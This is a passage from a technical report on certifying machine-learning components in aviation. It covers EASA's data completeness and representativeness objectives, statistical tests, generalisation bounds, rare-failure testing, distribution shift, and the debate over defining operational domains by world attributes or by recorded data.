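For test data, developers can avoid this conflict by weighting the error rate for each kind of input by its share of operation, as in the earlier runway example, but only if they know those shares. The conflict is harder to avoid for training data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the report of a research project for EASA, calls it a necessary trade-off, since developers have to amplify rare cases for a model to learn them.

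### Counting boxes

EASA's main suggestion for checking completeness (DM-07-1) is to split each parameter's range into intervals. This divides the domain into a grid of boxes, one for each combination of intervals, and developers count the data points in each box.

The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, boxes. The 110,000 runway images that Bougacha and colleagues produced could fill at most 1.1% of them.

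For evaluating the model's performance (LM-16) and the constituent's (IMP-12), EASA mentions something less demanding, "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". In software testing, this usually means that for any two parameters, every combination of their intervals appears at least once. The number of combinations is then

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125.$$

Each image has one value for each of the ten parameters, so it covers 45 pairs of values. A few dozen well-chosen images would be enough to cover every possible pair.

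Pairwise coverage needs few images because it ignores combinations of three or more conditions. The same ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three intervals, and one image contains 120 of them. A set of 40 images therefore includes at most 4,800, less than a third. A detector might fail only when the runway is wet, the sun is low and the aircraft is banking, and a test set could include every pair of these conditions without any image that has all three.

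Covering a pair once is also very weak evidence about performance. As with the LiDAR recordings, a 1% limit on the error rate requires 299 independent images without an error. About 7,500 well-balanced images could provide that many for every pair, but providing them for every box would take 2.9 billion. The error rate for a pair is also an average over the other eight parameters, so it can be low even when the rate for a particular combination is high.

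The result also depends on the width of the intervals, which EASA leaves to the applicant. With ten intervals per parameter instead of five, there are ten billion boxes and 4,500 pairs. A developer could make almost any data set look complete by choosing wide enough intervals, so the choice of width needs its own justification.

### Shrinking the grid for a collision-avoidance network

Stefani and colleagues keep the stricter criterion, in which every box must contain data, but first remove boxes that they consider impossible or irrelevant. In their method, developers combine related parameters where they can, work out how the remaining ones depend on each other, and turn those dependencies into rules that exclude boxes. They then choose the intervals, using finer ones for parameters that matter more to safety, and check which boxes contain data.

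They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has few enough parameters that they could skip the first step. The grid began with more than 55 million boxes:

| Input | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft's height relative to own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
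| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9 | 1 |

Reducing two of the inputs to a single interval left 192,000 boxes. Stefani and colleagues then excluded encounters in which the aircraft could not get dangerously close in the time available. They counted a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as dangerous. At 3,200 feet per minute an aircraft climbs or descends about 53.3 feet per second, so with $\tau$ seconds left the largest relevant height difference, in feet, is

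$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min(1{,}500,\; 100 + 53.3\,\tau).$$

With ten seconds left, the first rule excluded any aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below. A second rule excluded encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The two rules left 76,416 boxes.

Stefani and colleagues compared this grid with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes, but only 2,001 (2.62%) of the 76,416 that the rules allowed. The rules had excluded more than two-thirds of the boxes with data. The low coverage is not surprising, because the simulations were not designed to fill the grid. The most useful output is the list of 74,415 empty boxes, which developers can convert into new simulated encounters.

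Most of the reduction came from using a single interval for two of the inputs, which limits what full coverage would show. The other aircraft flew level in all the simulations, so the grid has no separate boxes for encounters in which it climbs or descends, even though the listed range includes them. A box also counts as covered after a test with only one of the nine kinds of previous advice.

Stefani and colleagues say that their rules discard no safety-relevant combination. This is plausible for the first rule, which assumes the fastest possible climb or descent. It is less convincing for the second, because the system's advice can change the aircraft's course. Suppose an aircraft is 200 feet below another and descending, with 20 seconds left. The second rule excludes this encounter as harmless. But a test should look for errors such as the network wrongly advising a climb at 600 feet per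 minute, which would bring the two aircraft level just as they met if the pilot complied at once.

A box also counts as covered if it contains a single data point, whether or not the network's advice there was right. Stefani and colleagues compare this with a model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the test reaches the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corrupted state affects the output. Covering a box meets only the first condition, so they regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

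### Testing the proportions

For representativeness (DM-07-2), EASA suggests standard statistical tests on single parameters, such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. It advises applicants to set requirements for the technique before choosing it. Otherwise, they could try several tests and report the one their data passed.

The chi-squared test is typical. Developers divide the parameter's range into $k$ bins and compare the number of data points in each bin, $O_i$, with the number they would expect from the target distribution. If $n$ is the number of data points and $p_i$ the target share for bin $i$, the test statistic is

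$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(O_i - n p_i)^2}{n p_i}.$$

If $\chi^2$ is too large, the test rejects the claim that the data came from the target distribution. But for the same proportions, $\chi^2$ grows with the size of the data set. Suppose that half of all approaches should be left of the centreline, and 50.2% of the images are. With 10,000 images, $\chi^2$ is 0.16, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With a million images it is 16, and the test rejects the data over a difference that hardly matters. A small data set can pass even when its proportions are badly wrong.

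Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran into this problem with the same kind of simulation data. The test rejected every parameter, including the time to closest approach, which was almost perfectly uniform, as it should have been. They therefore used two measures of how far the data are from the target. One is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size:

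$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / n}.$$

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is especially sensitive to regions where the target distribution calls for data but the data set has little or none. The paper treats a value of at least 0.4 for the first measure, or 0.5 for the second, as a failure. These thresholds are the paper's own guidelines, since EASA sets none.

A data set can do well on completeness but poorly on representativeness even for a single parameter, such as the relative height of the other aircraft. The data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled about 90% of the bins. But most of the points were within 500 feet of the aircraft's own height, while the target distribution extended broadly to 2,800 feet on either side. The divergence between the two distributions was 1.04, which is a clear failure of representativeness.

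Cramér's V for the same data was 0.17, which they rated as good, but the published values of V are probably too low. They report a V of 0.0013 for the time to closest approach. Even with all 1.97 million rows, this implies a $\chi^2$ of only about 3.3, whereas with 100 bins the test rejects only above about 123. The figures would be consistent if the calculation had also divided $\chi^2$ by 99, the number of bins minus one. In that case, the correct V for the height data would be about 1.7, and the data would fail on both measures.

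A failure can also mean that the target is wrong. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking the target from real operational data if possible, and otherwise from simulations, physical reasoning or expert judgement, in that order. In this case they had to assume a target. They acknowledge that real encounters tend to occur at small height differences, so the simulations may have been closer to reality than the broad target.

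Tests on single parameters also miss how the parameters combine. For example, half the images in a data set might show a distant runway in haze and the other half a nearby runway in clear air. If the two distances are equally common in operation, and so are the two kinds of weather, the data would pass the test for each parameter but contain no images of a nearby runway in haze. A check on pairs of parameters would find this gap.

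Stefani and colleagues propose testing the proportions first and then looking for missing combinations, because correcting the proportions adds data and changes which combinations are present. Filling in the missing combinations also changes the proportions, so developers may have to repeat both checks. The size of this change depends on how many data points they want in each box. One data point in each of the 74,415 empty boxes would enlarge the collision-avoidance data by less than 4%. Putting 299 in each would add about 22 million points, and the rare encounters would then far outnumber the rest.

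### The distribution discriminator

Brightness and altitude describe little of an image's content, and nobody could list every possible background. For images and other complex data, EASA mentions the distribution discriminator, a function that takes a whole data set and returns the probability that the set came from the required distribution. The discriminator comes from a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight.

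The discriminator must return a high probability for data sets from the required distribution and a low probability for all others. Developers can check both requirements without labelling any images. EASA does not specify how to build the discriminator or how reliable it must be.

One possible test is to train a second model to distinguish images in the data set from images recorded in flight. If it is right only about half the time, it has found no difference between them. It could probably easily separate computer-generated runway images from photographs, perhaps because the generated images lack camera noise. The developers would then have to find out whether that difference affects the runway detector.

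The second requirement is harder to verify because developers can test it only with foreign data they have thought to collect, such as night landings, motorways or images from a different camera. A discriminator that rejects all three could still accept a data set that contains no runways with unusual paint.

### From an approach path to a set of images

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* describes how a French team checked LARD, the forerunner of LARD 2.0. The team began with six parameters for the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from its aiming point and within 4 degrees of the centreline. The detector's domain was then the infinite set of images that a camera might record on such an approach, which nobody can check directly.

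The team therefore described the domain in terms of image properties, starting with geometry. Developers can use the aircraft's position and attitude and the camera's focal length to calculate where the runway may appear in the image and what shape it will have.

The second step was to have experts list the features that matter for recognising a runway:

- Primary features, such as the runway's four-sided shape and main markings, are fundamental to the task.
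- Secondary features, such as tyre marks or a control tower, may help, but the detector has to work without them.
- Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding vegetation, should make no difference.

The team added a fourth list for objects that a detector mistakes for runways. Cars and a central divider, for instance, indicate a motorway. How much a feature matters also depends on distance, because the painted markings may be invisible from several kilometres away.

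These lists give developers more to check than the six parameters do. If analysis showed that the trained model relied on green grass, they would know to add examples of runways surrounded by brown grass or snow. But a model may also rely on features missing from the lists.

To check completeness, the team plotted the aircraft's positions, which filled the approach cone. A world map showed that the airports were widely spread. Neither plot shows whether all combinations of position and attitude appear. Dividing each of the six parameters into five intervals gives only 15,625 boxes, so the team could have counted how many contained data.

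To check representativeness, the team compared the training and test images on features such as the runway's position, size and shape. The distributions were similar, but the data had two weaknesses. The runway appeared very large in only a few images, which might affect the detector close to landing. In the real footage, the runway also tended to be slightly low and to the right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit.

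The team assumed that the test set accurately represented the domain. The comparison could therefore show that the training images resembled the test images, but not that either resembled real approaches. The real footage did not include distances, so the team used the time left until landing instead. Most of the evidence depends on whether the synthetic images are realistic enough, but the team left that question for future work.

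### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project partly to find out which of these methods work. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it. They reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that affect how complete or representative a data set needs to be, including the performance the system must reach.

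The consortium tried the most promising methods on small data sets, then on larger ones that the testers knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks. The tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones.

One method is principal component analysis, which reduces data with many dimensions to two or three so that an expert can look for gaps and clusters on a plot. Other methods measure how varied the samples are, or how similar two data sets are. An expert still has to decide whether a gap in the plot matters, and the consortium cites a warning that people reading such plots are prone to cognitive bias.

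The methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but not about numerical representations of speech. No method measured completeness or representativeness directly, and none was good enough to use alone. In the executive summary of *Machine Learning Application Approval*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues also report that two ways of compensating for unbalanced data did not clearly improve how well the collision-avoidance model generalised. Developers therefore can't assume that balancing a data set will improve the model.

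The consortium concluded that the field is immature. Developers have to assess data sets case by case, usually with extensive expert work, and should combine several methods both before and after training. A main obstacle is the lack of reliable information about how often things happen in operation. EASA adopted much of this conclusion in Issue 02, including the need for expert judgement.

As a first step, the consortium suggests that developers document whether and how they ensured both properties, and why they chose that method. Experts could then judge whether it is sound. The documentation would also reveal choices that can decide whether a data set passes, such as the width of the intervals or an assumed target distribution.

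The MLEAP Consortium considers the available methods for assessing a data set's coverage reasonable for systems that sort inputs into classes, but much less developed for systems that transcribe speech. Transcription is closer than classification to what a language model does.

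## What does a guarantee tied to a distribution promise?

If developers can match the proportions of conditions in their test data to those in operation, they can calculate how far the measured error may be from the error in service. EASA asks for this calculation in objective LM-04, under which an applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits, with a stated probability, the difference between the measured error and the error on new inputs from the same distribution.

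### The generalisation gap

EASA defines the generalisation gap of a trained model $f$ as

$$G = \left| E_{\text{out}}(f) - E_{\text{in}}(f) \right|,$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the error to expect in operation. A bound has the form

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the training data were unrepresentative and the gap is larger. Because $\delta$ concerns the choice of data set, whereas $E_{\text{out}}$ is the share of images on which the detector fails, a bound that holds with 99% probability can apply to a detector that fails on half of all images.

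$E_{\text{out}}$ is an average, so it depends on how often each input occurs. A constituent ODD need not specify those frequencies, so the applicant has to add a reference distribution, the input distribution that the safety claim is about, to give LM-04 a definite meaning.

### A bound from the complexity of the model

A very flexible family of models can fit its training data by chance. In 1971, the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label yes or no in every possible combination. Straight lines on a plane can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3.

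EASA gives the bound

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the model family, $N$ is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. With a million examples, a VC dimension of 10,000 and a 1% chance of being wrong, the first term on top is about 53,000 and the second is 4.6. The gap is then below about 0.23, so a detector with 1% error in training could have 24% in operation. Greater confidence costs almost nothing, since reducing $\delta$ to one in a billion only raises the second term to 21. Greater precision is expensive. Getting the gap below 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples.

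For a VC dimension of one million, the same data give a limit of about 0.83, which is almost uninformative. A common textbook version of the formula has extra constants and gives a limit above 1. Image models often have millions of adjustable numbers, and their VC dimension is typically at least that large. EASA accepts that bounds for neural networks are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data.

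The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible distribution. It doesn't depend on which model the training produced, or on how much more regular runway images are than random ones. Other bounds use the size of the model's internal numbers, but Galibert and colleagues warn in their review for EASA that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation. Developers who chose the model with the best value could get one that does worse on new data.

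### A bound from test data

Until sharper bounds are available, EASA suggests getting them from the testing phase, where they don't depend on the model's complexity. The model is already fixed when the developers draw the test data, so they need a statement about only one model. Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left| E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{test}} \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

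where $E_{\text{test}}$ is the error on $n$ independent test examples. For 10,000 examples and a 1% chance of being wrong, this fixes the error rate to within about 0.016. That is 14 times tighter than the first VC bound, with a hundredth of the data. The drawback is that the developers can't also train on those examples.

The calculation also requires that the test data did not influence the model's training or selection. If the developers fix 100 candidate models in advance and choose the one that does best on the test, they must replace $2/\delta$ with $200/\delta$, which widens the limit only to 0.022. But if they look at the test errors and retrain, this correction no longer applies, because the number of models they could have ended up with is unknown. EASA warns that retraining and then repeating the test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

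Under Objective LM-14, the applicant verifies the bounds from LM-04 using the test data. If the applicant had derived the bounds from those same data, a meaningful check would need a second test set. EASA's Proposed Issue 03 separates the two steps more clearly. It splits LM-04 into one objective for before the fact and another for after, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

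### Sharper bounds for large models

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees no more than guessing would achieve. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks to 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained one for a three-layer network that read handwritten digits. They used a method called PAC-Bayes, in which developers assign a weight to each possible model before seeing the data. The bound then depends on how far training shifts those weights.

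Many later bounds apply only to an altered version of the model. One for the language model LLaMA 2 holds for a compressed copy that stores each internal number in two bits, and need not hold for the original. The 2025 paper instead gives bounds for networks as trained. In aviation, the restriction to compressed models may matter less, because developers often have to compress a model to fit the aircraft's hardware. If they use the same compression, the bound applies to the model installed on the aircraft.

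*Bound to Disagree* (2026) takes a related approach, using a surrogate model that is easier to certify. If the surrogate and the original give different answers on at most 2% of inputs, their error rates can differ by at most two percentage points. Developers can estimate this disagreement without labelled data.

For language models, the progress is real but the bounds are still a long way from measured performance. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports these results for two small models, as the average loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word):

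| Model | Random guessing | Guaranteed limit | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 bits | 14.84 bits | 7.37 bits |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 bits | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits |

A loss of $b$ bits is equivalent to choosing among $2^b$ equally likely tokens. The guaranteed upper limit on GPT-2 Small's loss is therefore equivalent to choosing among about 29,000 tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,000, while its measured loss is equivalent to choosing among about 165. With a smaller calibration set, the limit rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing at random from the whole vocabulary.

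Bounds are easier to obtain if developers keep the model fixed and choose only its prompt. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and giving them all equal weight in Hoeffding's inequality yields an error bound above 1 for 100 examples, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) obtains non-vacuous bounds by giving some prompts more weight in advance. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to models that learn from answers a program can check.

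### Rare failures and aviation's targets

A margin of 0.016 is no help when the target is one failure in a million. If the developers have seen no failures at all, they can do better. With a true failure rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so $n$ trials without a failure support a failure rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation gave 299 error-free recordings for a 1% limit. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one of them fails.

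For airliners, the usual targets depend on how severe the consequences of a failure are:

| Consequence | Highest rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | One in a billion | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | One in 10 million | 30 million |
| Major | One in 100,000 | 300,000 |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous flight. EASA excludes learned components from the first two rows for now, which leaves 300,000 hours as the highest remaining requirement. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could collect those hours in a year with the component running in the background, but an ordinary flight-test programme could not.

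The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same landing are not. Suppose a runway camera takes 30 images a second during the last two minutes of each approach, or 3,600 per landing. A million images without a miss would then come from about 280 landings. If each image counts as a trial, the rule of three supports a miss rate below three in a million per image. It is safer to count each landing as a trial, which supports only a miss rate below about 1.1% per landing.

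Aviation engineers don't normally have to prove such rates by testing one component. For conventional software, they rely on development assurance and don't estimate a failure rate. To show such a rate for the whole system, they combine components. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Two cameras in the same fog would not fail independently.

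### Averages and individual inputs

All these results concern an average over inputs. If one runway receives 0.5% of landings, a detector that fails on every approach to that runway and nowhere else has an error rate of 0.5%. A large test would measure that rate accurately, but the failure rate for crews landing on that runway would be 100%.

Models that output estimates of their uncertainty have the same limitation. The National Academies describe prediction sets, in which a classifier returns several possible labels that are guaranteed to include the right one with, say, 99% probability. The standard guarantee also holds only on average, so the sets could omit the right label much more often in rare conditions. Dividing the domain and testing each part separately only narrows the range of conditions that each average covers.

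A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set. Christensen and colleagues obtain one for two simplified collision-avoidance systems with the Safety Net, which stores the original lookup table's advice for every entry that a neural network gets wrong. They trained and checked the networks on every entry in the table. For the vertical system, nine networks gave the right advice for 97.77% of about 36 million entries. The networks and corrections take up 223 megabytes, compared with at least four gigabytes for a table-only version of the full system.

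The combined system always agrees with the table, so Christensen and colleagues argue that its generalisation gap is exactly zero. This doesn't depend on any distribution, so a change in traffic patterns can't affect it. However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table. An aircraft's real height and speed usually lie between those points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one. The advice for that point may not suit the real situation, and the table itself may be wrong.

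Nobody can list every image a camera could produce. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no small change to a given image alters the output, but EASA notes that the methods currently appear limited to such local checks. The National Academies add that researchers compare these methods on images and networks orders of magnitude smaller than those used in current perception models. They also note that changes in the weather often can't be described as simple changes to an image. Developers of a runway detector therefore have to rely mostly on average performance, which is of little use against someone who deliberately searches for failures.

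### When the distribution changes

Suppose a detector has a 1% error rate on 10,000 test images, which puts the true rate below 2.6%. In service, 5% of images show runways with unfamiliar paint, and the detector misses all of them. Its error rate rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. The 2.6% bound was correct for the distribution the developers tested.

Some recent work extends guarantees to distributions near the original. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) does this by limiting both how far the inputs move and how sensitive the model's loss is to the movement. In its simplest form, this kind of bound is

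$$R_Q \le R_P + L\rho.$$

$R_P$ is the average loss on the original distribution, and $R_Q$ is the average loss in use. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the average distance inputs must move to turn one into the other, is at most $\rho$. $L$ is the most the loss can rise per unit of distance. With the invented values $R_P = 0.02$, $L = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the average loss in use is at most $0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.07$.

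The conditions for such a guarantee are demanding. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) assumes that the inputs occupy a bounded region and that the loss has an upper limit and never changes faster than a fixed rate. A simple count of misses does not meet the last condition, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the detector changes its answer. Developers have to use a smoother measure, which reflects less directly how often the detector misses a runway.

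They also need a value for $\rho$, and estimating one takes data from the new conditions. Even the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from is hard to make small. *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that for inputs with many dimensions $k$, the allowance needed for this distance shrinks only as $N^{-1/k}$, where $N$ is the number of examples. Halving the allowance takes $2^k$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten dimensions. Images have far more dimensions than that, although real images vary in fewer ways than their pixel counts suggest.

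Without an estimate, developers can declare a limit on how far the new distribution may be from the old one. The guarantee in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) covers corrupted images and other natural variations as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the old one, but someone still has to show that it does. A wide limit also has a drawback. The National Academies warn that a model built to withstand every distribution in a range may be so conservative that it performs poorly.

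A missing parameter can invalidate even these guarantees. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* assumes that how often each input occurs may change, but that the right answer for each input stays the same. That assumption fails in the takeoff example, where the domain omits air temperature. Altitude and Mach number could have the same distribution on hot days as on cold ones. Then $\rho$ would be zero and the bound would allow no increase in loss, even though the correct response is different on a hot day.

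## Should a domain be described by the world or by the data?

The guarantee failed in the takeoff example because nobody had listed air temperature as a parameter. Developers could list more conditions. They could also describe the domain by their data, counting an input as inside the domain if it is close enough to the data they collected.

### The case for world attributes

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) puts the traditional view in mathematical form. A domain has attributes $A_1, \dots, A_n$, each with a set of possible values, and it consists of permitted combinations of those values:

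$$D \subseteq A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n.$$

At any time and place, sensors measure one value for each attribute, and the vehicle is inside its domain if that combination of values belongs to $D$.

People who know nothing about the model can use a description based on world attributes. An airline can tell its pilots not to rely on the runway detector in fog, and a regulator can ask for evidence about fog. After an accident, a court can establish from weather reports whether there was fog, and the answer doesn't depend on which model was in use. World attributes also supply the stated context that every safety claim needs, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025).

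Experts can list the conditions in a domain before anyone has collected data. For a drone detector in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024), experts supplied scenarios with attributes such as the type of drone and the sun's position. Engineers turned these into a domain for the system and then refined it for the ML constituent. A list like this can include conditions that nobody has recorded yet, so developers can see what data they still need to collect.

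The formal definition treats a domain as complete once it specifies all the relevant attributes. Its weak point is the word "relevant", because which attributes are relevant depends partly on the model.

### The York argument

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on such lists will lead engineers to miss safety problems. Both work at the University of York, as do Paterson and colleagues.

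Engineers can state the temperatures at which a physical component works because they designed it for that range, and a simple sensor can detect when the range is exceeded. A human operator also understands the operating conditions in broadly the same way as the designers, and can act when those conditions change. An autonomous system with a learned component has neither advantage. The model processes arrays of numbers without using concepts such as rain or road layout, so the inputs on which it works may not match the domain that people wrote.

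Ryan and McDermid give two examples. In the first, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. In the second, an automated car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software had repeatedly reclassified her and lost track of where she was going.

They conclude that a tighter domain, more edge cases and more training data will at best "plug a few more holes". The effort may be out of proportion to the benefit and may create false confidence.

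The street art example supports this better than the Tempe crash does, because few people would think of listing murals. A person pushing a bicycle across a road is easy to list, so the crash mainly shows that a system can fail on something ordinary.

Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design the model. Developers would then "interrogate" the trained model to find its actual domain, and safety engineers would look for ways to compensate elsewhere in the system for gaps between the two. The developers would retrain the model only if a gap posed a serious risk and nobody had a better remedy. They would also stop assuming that conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are equally hard for the model.

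The proposal has no worked method yet, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal workings into terms that safety engineers can use. Retraining could also change the actual domain, so the engineers might have to repeat much of their analysis after each update.

Another difficulty is that the "actual domain" is close to what Dario and colleagues call the model scope, which they describe as purely theoretical. To find it exactly, developers would need the right answer for every possible input. In practice they can only try some inputs, and they need another description of the domain to choose them.

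### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

Some of the best evidence for the York argument comes from shortcut learning in medical imaging. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not in general, like the snow behind the bears.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the images from one institution were labelled as pneumonia, against about 1% at each of the others. A model trained on images from the first institution and one of the others had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from the third. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

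The model could have done well on the first test without learning much about lungs. Ranking the images solely by institution would have scored 0.861, and Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the institution almost perfectly. A domain specified only as "chest X-rays for pneumonia screening" would have covered all three institutions.

Adding the institution to the list would only partly solve the problem. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. It scored 0.76 on the first set (9,860 patients) and 0.67 on the second (5,893 patients). Guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The collection periods overlapped, but the second continued for another 11 months. Part of the difference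 can come from how researchers divide the data, so Shenouda and colleagues also redivided the first set 200 times.

A model can also fail on a subgroup that its labels conceal. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", a label that covers solid and subsolid tumours in different parts of the lung. The paper looks for such subgroups in three ways: adding the missing labels and measuring performance again, searching the model's errors for patterns, and comparing error rates across groups of similar images found by an algorithm. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets. In one case, a classifier for collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, although these patients most needed the diagnosis.

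Any doctor could name a chest drain, but the labels did not include it. This evidence supports improving lists and records at least as much as it supports abandoning world attributes. Other causes are harder to name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) discusses failures caused by characteristics of the image signal that no clinical log records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) mentions artefacts specific to one site, and notes that important failures don't always correspond to the information developers have about each image. A description of the data has an advantage in these cases, because software can measure the image itself.

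Looking inside the model may not reveal these causes. Researchers often group images by the network's internal representation of them, but training tends to make a network discard variations that seem irrelevant to its task. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* calls this a paradox, since the representation may have lost the differences researchers hope to find. The York proposal could have the same problem.

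### Building a domain from records

Werner and colleagues start from the concept of operations. Christensen and colleagues instead draw the boundary afterwards, scoring each new point by its affinity to recorded conditions. Developers first set aside some of the records from inside the domain to choose the affinity threshold. They then merge any of the remaining records from inside the domain that match to within the recording equipment's precision, so that repeating a condition does not enlarge the domain.

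Around each record $i$ that is left, they place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, which gives the record's affinity to a new point $x$:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right).$$

Here $x_k$ is the point's value for parameter $k$, $x_{ik}$ is the record's value and $w_{ik}$ is the kernel's width. The affinity is 0.61 if the point is one width away in a single parameter, and 0.01 if it is three widths away. The formula given earlier combines the affinities into one score, and the method shrinks the kernels near any outside example that scores too high.

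Each kernel's width depends on how closely packed the records are. With $N$ records, it can reach $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times the typical gap between neighbours, or about 3.7 gaps for 622,110 records. An isolated record gets a much narrower kernel. The domain therefore bridges small gaps between records but extends only slightly beyond an isolated one.

Developers choose the threshold by deciding how often they will tolerate wrongly excluding a condition. With 999 records set aside and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the domain. This calculation does not limit how often the method wrongly admits a condition.

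People still have to choose the parameters and the measure of distance. In the collision-avoidance tests, the parameters were world attributes such as relative altitude and speed, so only the boundary came from the data. The distance measure treats bearings of 179 and −179 degrees as 358 degrees apart, although they differ by only two degrees.

### Tests against known domains

Christensen and colleagues first ran Monte Carlo tests. They defined a domain, drew random records from it, and checked how well the method recovered the domain. One domain was a square with a corner cut off. They varied the number of records from 3 to 10,000, tested each result on 100,000 points, and repeated the whole procedure five times. The score for separating inside from outside points, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.73 with five records to 0.95 with 50 and 0.999 with 10,000.

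They also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every record. On a banana-shaped domain with 1,000 records, the method scored 0.78 on the overlap measure used for the railway images, and the hull scored 0.34. A five-dimensional domain was much harder. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly admitted 86% of the points outside the domain, which is a good reason to calibrate the threshold.

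The collision-avoidance tests covered a vertical system, with 622,110 records, and a horizontal one, with 385,925. More than 99% of the test points that the method admitted were inside the known domains. But at the calibrated threshold it admitted only 59% of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. Large parts of both domains contained no recorded encounters.

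Even these percentages overstate how well the method did, because half of the million test points for each system were recorded states that Christensen and colleagues had moved slightly. They spread the other half evenly over ranges 10% wider than the known domain. The published figures imply that, even at the loosest threshold, the method recovered almost none of the vertical domain's evenly spread points if the 10% was added at each end, or a little under a quarter if it was added in total.

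The method gives a low score to any region without records, whether or not the conditions there are dangerous. Developers can find out whether they are dangerous only by testing there or by reasoning about the physics.

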